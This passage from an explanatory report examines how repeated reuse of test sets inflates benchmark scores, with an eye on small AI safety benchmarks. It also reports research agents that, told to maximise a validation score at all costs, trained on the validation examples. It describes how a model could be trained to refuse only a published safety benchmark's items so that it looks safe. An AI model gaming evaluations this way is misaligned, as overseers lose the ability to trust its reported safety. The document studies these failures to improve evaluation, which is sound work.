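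They tested the automatic version against their attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 secret labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They also applied the automatic version to 1,785 submissions from a real competition to predict the quality of photographs. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This test shows that the Ladder preserves a useful ranking, but the competition had little overfitting to prevent.

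If several teams share a benchmark and each has its own Ladder, they could pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a required test-set size that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

For a safety benchmark, the guarantee again requires many more items than most developers have. Blum and Hardt's formula requires tens of thousands of items to keep the error within 10 points over ten versions, with steps of 5 points. The Ladder also hides setbacks, because if a new version refuses fewer harmful requests than the last one, the evaluator repeats the old, better score. That is acceptable in a competition, where only the winner matters, but a safety report has to describe the version that people will use. The Ladder is better suited to dangerous-capability tests, where a new record is the result that calls for action.

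### Passing on the unused error rate

Feng and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, wanted a method for test sets of a few hundred cases. One natural use is medical software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers products whose makers plan updates in advance, and each update may need testing.

They start from the tree of verdicts and give each possible test a share of the overall error rate. A plain Bonferroni correction keeps these shares fixed. Their graphical procedures, which represent the tests as a network, pass a test's share on to later tests when a version is approved. If the version is really better, approving it is not an error, so later tests can use the share. Fixed-sequence testing, described earlier, passes on the full 5% in the same way.

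Feng and colleagues developed two refinements:

- **Correlation between submitted versions.** If a developer submits two nearly identical versions in a row and the evaluator denies the first, testing the second adds little new risk of error. The procedure can therefore set a less strict standard for it.
- **Correlation with a written plan.** The developer specifies in advance exactly how each update would be made without any feedback. The evaluator tests the real updates while allowing for their similarity to the planned ones, and keeps the planned versions' results secret.

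The researchers simulated a developer who tried to overfit a test set of 100 cases through 50 modifications. The starting model used the true formula behind the data, so every modification was unacceptable. In 75% of runs, testing each modification at the 10% level without correction led to at least one approval. By the end, the uncorrected tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by an average of 0.025. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) All the corrected procedures kept the chance of a wrong approval at the intended 10%.

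To see how many good updates the procedures would approve, the researchers simulated a developer who retrained a model as new data arrived. The test set had 800 cases and the developer could submit 15 updates:

| Procedure | Average approvals |
|---|---|
| Plain Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Passing on shares | 4.5 |
| Passing on shares, with correlation between submitted versions | 5 |
| Passing on shares, with correlation to a written plan | 5.5 |

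The final approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with the plain correction. Passing on the shares produced most of the extra approvals and is the easiest part to carry out.

The ranking was the same in a test on hospital data, where a model predicted dangerously low blood pressure in intensive-care patients 30 minutes ahead. The test set had 500 admissions, and there were again 15 modifications. The differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

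The written plan would be hard to apply to large language models. Feng and colleagues' planned updates were small models that take little time to train, but an AI developer would have to train a second series of large models just for comparison. Using the correlation between versions that the developer has already submitted would require almost nothing extra.

A newer method, REUSE, applies the tree to AI agents that rewrite their own code or prompts (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, 2026). It compares each candidate with the current system on the same tasks, counts the tasks on which only one succeeds, and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to favour the candidate so strongly. The agent learns only whether the evaluator has promoted a candidate.

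If there are K candidates per round and p earlier promotions, REUSE gives each comparison in round t an error rate of

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where α is the overall error rate and C(t − 1, p) counts the ways in which the promotions could have fallen among the earlier rounds. With one candidate per round and α at 5%, the first comparison has an error rate of 1.25%. In the fifth round, the rate is 0.083% after no promotions and 0.0023% after two. The standard therefore becomes stricter with success, whereas Feng and colleagues' procedures relax it. In return, nobody has to fix the number of rounds in advance, and REUSE also gives a lower bound on the total improvement.

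Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates, and the evaluation sets had 2,000 or 10,000 examples. REUSE made no false promotions, while up to 20.7% of promotions under other rules were false, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. These evaluation sets were at least 20 times the size of the running example, so REUSE would approve far fewer real improvements on a small safety benchmark.

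### Why many category scores are harder to protect

Blum and Hardt suggested that their method, the Ladder, might explain why reuse sometimes does little harm. If developers respond only to clear improvements on the previous best score, they are in effect using the Ladder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this explanation weakens when a benchmark has several scores, because there are then many ways to be the best.

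Suppose three versions have these scores on two categories of a safety test:

| Version | Category 1 | Category 2 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Only version 2 sets a new record on the average score. But version 3 scores highest on category 2, so a leaderboard for users who care only about that category must reveal version 3's score too. Allouah and Duchi define a benchmark's frontier capacity as the largest number of successive versions that can each beat all earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting of the categories. The larger this number, the more the answers reveal about the hidden items.

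They then ask how large a test set must be to track the best score under every weighting over k submissions. For a fixed number of categories, the required size grows with log k, as it does when the developer chooses all the submissions in advance. Once the number of categories reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k, as it does for general adaptive questions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

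The proof of the √k result uses the leaderboard to answer arbitrary questions about the hidden data. Allouah and Duchi construct a series of score profiles in which each new profile is the best under its own weighting, then add to each one a small amount that depends on the answer to a question. Because the new submission always wins, its published score reveals the answer, which the developer can use to choose the next question. The result holds even if the evaluator reveals only the name of an approximate winner.

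Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, publishes a noisy version of a new profile only if it clearly improves on the earlier ones under some permitted weighting of the categories. The required test set size still grows exponentially with the number of categories until it reaches the √k limit. Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users can compare versions on only one category at a time, √k growth begins when the number of categories is comparable to k rather than to log k.

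### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four real benchmarks. For each one, they picked two models that tended to fail on different questions. They then created thousands of routers, each using a random rule to decide which of the two models would answer each question. These routers have no real skill at choosing, but some will do well on a given set of questions by luck.

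They submitted the routers under two kinds of feedback. With overall feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only when it was the highest so far. With category feedback, the attacker saw a router's category scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well in every category and better in at least one. The attacker then combined the promising routers into one final router by majority vote. They used 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others, and repeated every attack 250 times, each time dividing the questions differently into reused and held-out sets.

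| Benchmark | Categories | Reused questions | Score gap: category / overall feedback | False winners: category / overall feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 / 3.86 points | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100% / 61.2% |
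| Average | | | 8.36 / 4.14 | 95.2% / 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions at any point during an attack. The table gives its 90th percentile, so one attack in ten had a larger gap. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

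The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw scores for about 1,018 random routers when given category feedback, but only about two when given overall feedback. Requiring a larger improvement before releasing a score reduced false winners. On that benchmark, a half-point margin lowered their rate to 66.8% with category feedback and 8.4% with overall feedback. Larger margins eventually also hid real improvements.

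A safety report with separate scores for cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-harm and other risks is exposed to this problem. It usually gives every score for every version, which is more than the attacker saw. Different readers also care about different risks, so a developer has reason to respond to each score. Even if the report gives only yes-or-no verdicts, ten categories can produce 1,024 different answers for one version. Over five versions, the tree contains about 11 trillion possible tests. To pass a Bonferroni correction, a version then needs a gain of 7.8 standard errors in a category, compared with 2.9 for a single overall verdict.

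The attack shows what deliberate misuse can do under conditions far from ordinary development. Developers don't submit 32,768 random combinations of two models, and real changes usually have some purpose beyond fitting the test. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work produces the same error. Their growth rates leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many items a report on five versions needs.

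### Five versions in the running example

Suppose a developer has a released model and plans five new versions. The benchmark contains harmful requests, a pass is a safe response, and the developer wants to claim that each approved version would also be safer on new requests. The simplest of Feng and colleagues' procedures would work as follows:

1. Divide the 100 items at random. The developer gets 50 for tuning, and an evaluator keeps the other 50 for reporting.
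2. Give each of the 31 possible tests an equal share of the 5% error rate, or about 0.16%.
3. Run each new version ten times on every reporting item and compare it with the version approved most recently.
4. Tell the developer only whether the new version is approved.
5. After an approval, add the successful test's share to the share of the next test.

With 50 reporting items, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points. The evaluator's records might look like this:

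| New version | Shares available | Gain needed | Measured gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.8 points | 13.0 points | Approved |
| 2 | 2 | 10.9 | 11.2 | Approved |
| 3 | 3 | 10.3 | 4.0 | Denied |
| 4 | 1 | 11.8 | 7.0 | Denied |
| 5 | 1 | 11.8 | 9.0 | Denied |

Version 2 passes only because version 1's approval added a second share. Version 3 fails despite using all three available shares, so versions 4 and 5 get only one share each. Version 5 would have passed an uncorrected test, which requires a gain of 6.6 points.

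The procedure protects against false approvals but misses many real improvements. A version that is truly 10 points safer than the approved one has about a 33% chance of passing with one share. If the developer had fixed all five versions in advance, each would need a gain of 9.3 points to pass, and the same version would pass about 57% of the time.

For a fixed-benchmark claim, the developer can use all 100 items and see every result. Each comparison then needs ten new trials per item for each version, new and approved. An error rate of 1% per test is enough. The standard error is 1.1 points, so a gain of about 2.5 points would show that a version is safer on these 100 requests.

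## How much has reuse distorted real benchmark results?

On the benchmarks researchers have checked, years of reuse have distorted scores far less than a deliberate attack could. Most of those benchmarks have thousands of items, and most of the researchers asked whether the best models were still the best. But a safety developer may have only 100 items and wants to know whether one model is above a threshold.

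### Rebuilt image benchmarks

The most direct way to look for distortion is to create new items the same way as the old ones and run the same models on both. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled images that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions.

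Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Their first attempt at CIFAR-10, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found drops of 4% to 10%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

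Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from fitting models to the old test images, the distribution gap from differences between the old and new images, and the rest from chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about 1 point at most. Comparing models helps separate the two gaps, which a single model's scores can't do. Later models had more opportunity to fit the old images, so adaptive reuse should have made their gains smaller on the new set. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet set came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one.

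This is good evidence against growing distortion, but Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could still have raised every model's score by the same amount. They suggest that researchers may have avoided worse overfitting because they built only on clear improvements, as in the Ladder, or because the models they tried were too similar to fit the test set in very different ways.

Much of the ImageNet drop came from a selection error like the one in the running example. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten annotators whether each candidate image showed the named object, then chose new images whose approval rates matched those of the originals. The original images had already been screened for quality, while the candidates included many poor ones. A candidate with a high approval rate was therefore more likely than an original with the same rate to have scored well by chance, and the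 chosen images were harder than their rates suggested.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed each image in both sets to 40 new annotators. The average approval rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new images had scored slightly higher in the first round. After correcting for this difference, they could not explain about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the original 11.7-point drop. Those 3.6 points include any adaptive overfitting and other differences between the sets.

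They also give a simple model of the error, in which the candidates' true approval rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the originals' rates follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. If n annotators judge each image, the chosen set is a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution and the rest has the same distribution as the unscreened candidates. With α = β = 2, the share with the intended distribution is 71% for 10 annotators and 91% for 40.

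In another check, Engstrom and colleagues split the original annotations, using five annotators per image to choose the images and holding out the rest. On the chosen images, the average approval rate from those five was 2 to 3 points higher than the rate from the held-out annotators. This is trial splitting with annotators as the trials, and it revealed the selection error without new data.

### Kaggle competitions

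Rebuilding a test set makes it hard to tell overfitting from a change in the items. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, avoids most of this problem by randomly splitting each competition's test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, and their private scores decide the winner.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap per competition was mostly within 2 points, and these averages were scattered evenly around zero. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though the relationship varies considerably.

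One competition, to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples. Among the top tenth of submissions, public accuracy was about 1 point too high. The competitors had enough feedback to inflate their scores much more. With the same number of random submissions on a yes-or-no test set of the same size, the majority-vote attack described earlier would score about 64%, when its true accuracy is 50%.

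Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, and another had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people. The other three had very small test sets, with as few as 90 examples in one part. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers and suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

These small competitions are the most relevant to a safety developer, but they don't settle how much reuse distorted the scores. Every submission in a competition is scored on the same split, so an easy public part raises all the public scores. One of the three competitions had 209 examples in each part. If accuracy was around 80%, the split alone would give the gap between public and private scores a standard error of 3.9 points.

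### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation in a controlled experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how fast a model learns. The textbook rule is to choose them on a validation set and report results on a separate test set, much like item splitting. Developers broke this rule for some widely used models. The official test labels were secret, so they chose settings and reported results on the same labelled examples.

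The researchers used five benchmarks. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small artificial version of a digit-recognition test. The other three are language tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

For each benchmark, they took eight model designs and ran the following procedure 30 times for each design:

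1. Divide the examples at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. Pick the model that does best on the validation set and the one that does best on the test set.
4. Compare the two models' accuracy on the test set.

The difference in step 4 is the inflation from tuning on the test set. This took 7,200 models per benchmark, or 36,000 in all.

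| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation | Range over the eight designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.8 points | 1.26 to 2.81 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

The inflation is mostly larger on benchmarks with smaller test sets. We would expect this if the inflation comes from luck, which matters less in a larger test set, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The researchers also tested their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images from Recht and colleagues. Allowing for random variation, the models tuned on the test set did no better on these images than those tuned on the validation set.

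In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Fregonara and colleagues therefore describe the effect as real but mild. This comparison is less reassuring for a pass bar, because averaging over more runs reduces random variation but not the inflation.

The effect on rankings depended on how many designs were tuned on the test set. When only one was, and the others were tuned on the validation set, it overtook a better design in 18 of 40 cases. When all the designs were tuned on the test set, the winner never changed, and the full rankings stayed the same on three benchmarks. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places, but the pairs were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, respectively.

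If reuse inflates every model's score equally, the differences between models stay the same, but a model can pass a fixed threshold that it would otherwise have failed.

The experiment also leaves out adaptive reuse. The 30 sets of hyperparameters did not depend on earlier results, so a Bonferroni correction could account for the choice among them. The researchers acknowledge that people who adjust their settings after each result could overfit more.

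### Research agents and short descriptions

AI agents can now do this kind of adaptive tuning by themselves. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether agents overfit when they query a benchmark repeatedly. They gave agents based on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, including classifying images, modelling language and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. An agent called the explorer edited a training program, trained a model and received its score on a hidden validation set, for up to several hundred rounds. The researchers kept a separate set of examples that they never used for feedback.

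On all eight tasks, the scores on the two sets stayed close, with no sign of overfitting. The researchers attribute this to successful solutions being easy to describe. A short description such as "use this design, this optimiser and this batch size" has little room for details about particular validation examples.

The argument has a mathematical form. Suppose each model depends on the validation set only through a message from a list of M possible messages, fixed in advance. With n validation examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the validation score of every such model is at most

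√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

The researchers tested how short the messages could be by having a second agent summarise the explorer's solution in at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent, the reproducer, then built a model using only this summary, some starter code and the training data. They repeated this at each of the 41 points where an explorer had set a new best score. With 32 tokens, the reproducer beat the explorer's result or came within 5% of it in 38 cases. With no summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt.

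The experiment supports the explanation better than the formula does. With 5,000 validation examples, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 95% confidence, the formula allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token summary. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose because it counts every possible token string, including nonsense.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. It did at least as well on all eight tasks as an explorer that saw exact scores. This feedback also gives much tighter bounds, because few sequences of yes-or-no answers are possible. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the 95% margins on the five classification tasks ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps between the two sets ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

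The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs and letting them see the validation examples. Some agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the unused set. A reproducer with a 128-token summary failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

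A safety team could use the same test on a prompt or a grader. One person writes a short description of what makes it work, and a colleague who hasn't seen the benchmark builds a new version from the description. If the new version does much worse, the original may have been fitted to particular benchmark items, or the description may have left out something useful.

The good result from the first experiment applies less well to safety teams, because the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples and the agents saw only an overall score. Staff who read transcripts to improve a prompt see individual items, as the agents did when they overfitted, though staff usually have better motives.

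### Small models trained on the test answers

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested how high a weak model could score by cheating. They trained models with fewer than 250 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on the questions and answers from HELM Lite, a public collection of ten tests in areas such as medicine, law, translation and mathematics.

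A model with 69 million parameters, trained on nine of the ten tests, beat the best public leaderboard score as of May 2025 on all nine. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, it scored 88.5%, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On OpenBookQA, the one test left out of its training, it scored 0%, compared with 97.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenBookQA is multiple choice, so guessing would get some answers right. A score of zero suggests that the model had not learned to give answers in the required form.

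A high score on a public benchmark is therefore not enough to show ability. But the cheating was easy to expose because these models could do almost nothing else. A large model trained on the same answers would still do well on other tests, so its inflated score would be harder to notice.

A developer could use the same trick to make a model look safe by training it to refuse the 100 harmful requests in a published benchmark. The model might still comply with similar requests elsewhere. Trial splitting would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal leakage. Hasan and colleagues recommend combining public benchmarks with private or regularly changing ones.

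### A rebuilt safety benchmark

At least one safety-related benchmark has a replication with fresh items. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They wrote new questions in the "misconceptions" category without using language models, then ran four checks that the new questions resembled the old ones:

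- **Difficulty.** Three models whose training data predated TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets.
- **Meaning.** The new questions had to be about as similar to one another as the old ones were, according to a program that measures similarity of meaning.
- **Machine detection.** A model trained to tell the two sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.
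- **Human detection.** People saw two old questions and one new one, and had to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

They then tested 20 language models on both sets, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. These figures are much larger than those from the tuning experiment, and the public scores make the models look more truthful than they are.

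The comparison can't separate leakage from tuning. Leakage probably contributed, because other researchers found that these three models could fill in a hidden answer option word for word on 10% to 15% of TruthfulQA questions. The new questions may also be slightly harder. The difficulty check had margins of error as wide as 8 points, so it could have missed a difference of several points. It also used three weak models, and questions that are equally hard for them may not be equally hard for GPT-4.

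Haimes and colleagues also applied their checks to GSM1k, another rebuilt benchmark, which imitates the school mathematics problems in GSM8k. Its creators had reported accuracy drops of up to 13%. GSM1k failed the checks, so some of those drops may reflect differences between the two sets of problems.

It is unclear whether anyone has rebuilt a test of dangerous abilities in this way. The TruthfulQA results may not apply to a test with secret items, because TruthfulQA's questions were public.

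### Why stable rankings don't protect a pass bar

The ImageNet results show how a verdict can change while the ranking stays the same. Suppose a regulator had set a pass bar of 70%. These four models would have passed on the old images and failed on the new ones:

| Model | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% |
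| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |

The models rank in the same order on both sets. According to the straight-line formula, any model that scored between 70% and about 81% on the old images would get a different verdict on the new ones. Most of the drop came from how the researchers chose the images, so a threshold can change in meaning when the items change, even without overfitting.

Small inflation also matters when a score is near a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.8 points below Anthropic's 50% threshold on hard coding problems, a gap equal to the average inflation on RTE. Tuning prompts to raise the score could let an unsafe model pass a test of safe behaviour, whereas on a test of dangerous abilities it errs on the side of caution because it makes the model look more capable.

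Inflation is likely to be larger on a small benchmark. Suppose the developer in the earlier example tries 30 prompts instead of ten, all equally good but each suited to different items. With 100 items and ten trials each, the best prompt's score will be about 8.4 points higher than it would get on new items. With 10,000 items, the difference will be only 0.8 points. Real prompts usually have more in common than these, which would reduce both figures.

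Limited feedback also helps less on a small benchmark. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that even the Ladder can allow severe overfitting when there is little data. With 5,000 examples, the simplest bound for yes-or-no feedback in the research-agent study was 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 examples, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points.

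Inflation is also harder to detect with so few items. Suppose a developer writes 100 fresh items and runs one model version ten times on each old and new item. With the intraclass correlation of 0.744 used earlier, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of 5.9 points, so a gap would have to be at least about 12 points to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting an inflation of 5 points would take about 1,100 items in each set.

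The developer can estimate inflation more precisely by also running an older version of the model that nobody tuned on the old items. If the new version has improved more on the old items than on the fresh ones, the extra gain is a sign of inflation. If the two versions' pass rates have a correlation of 0.8 across items, the standard error falls to 4.0 points, and the developer would detect an inflation of about 8 points about half the time.
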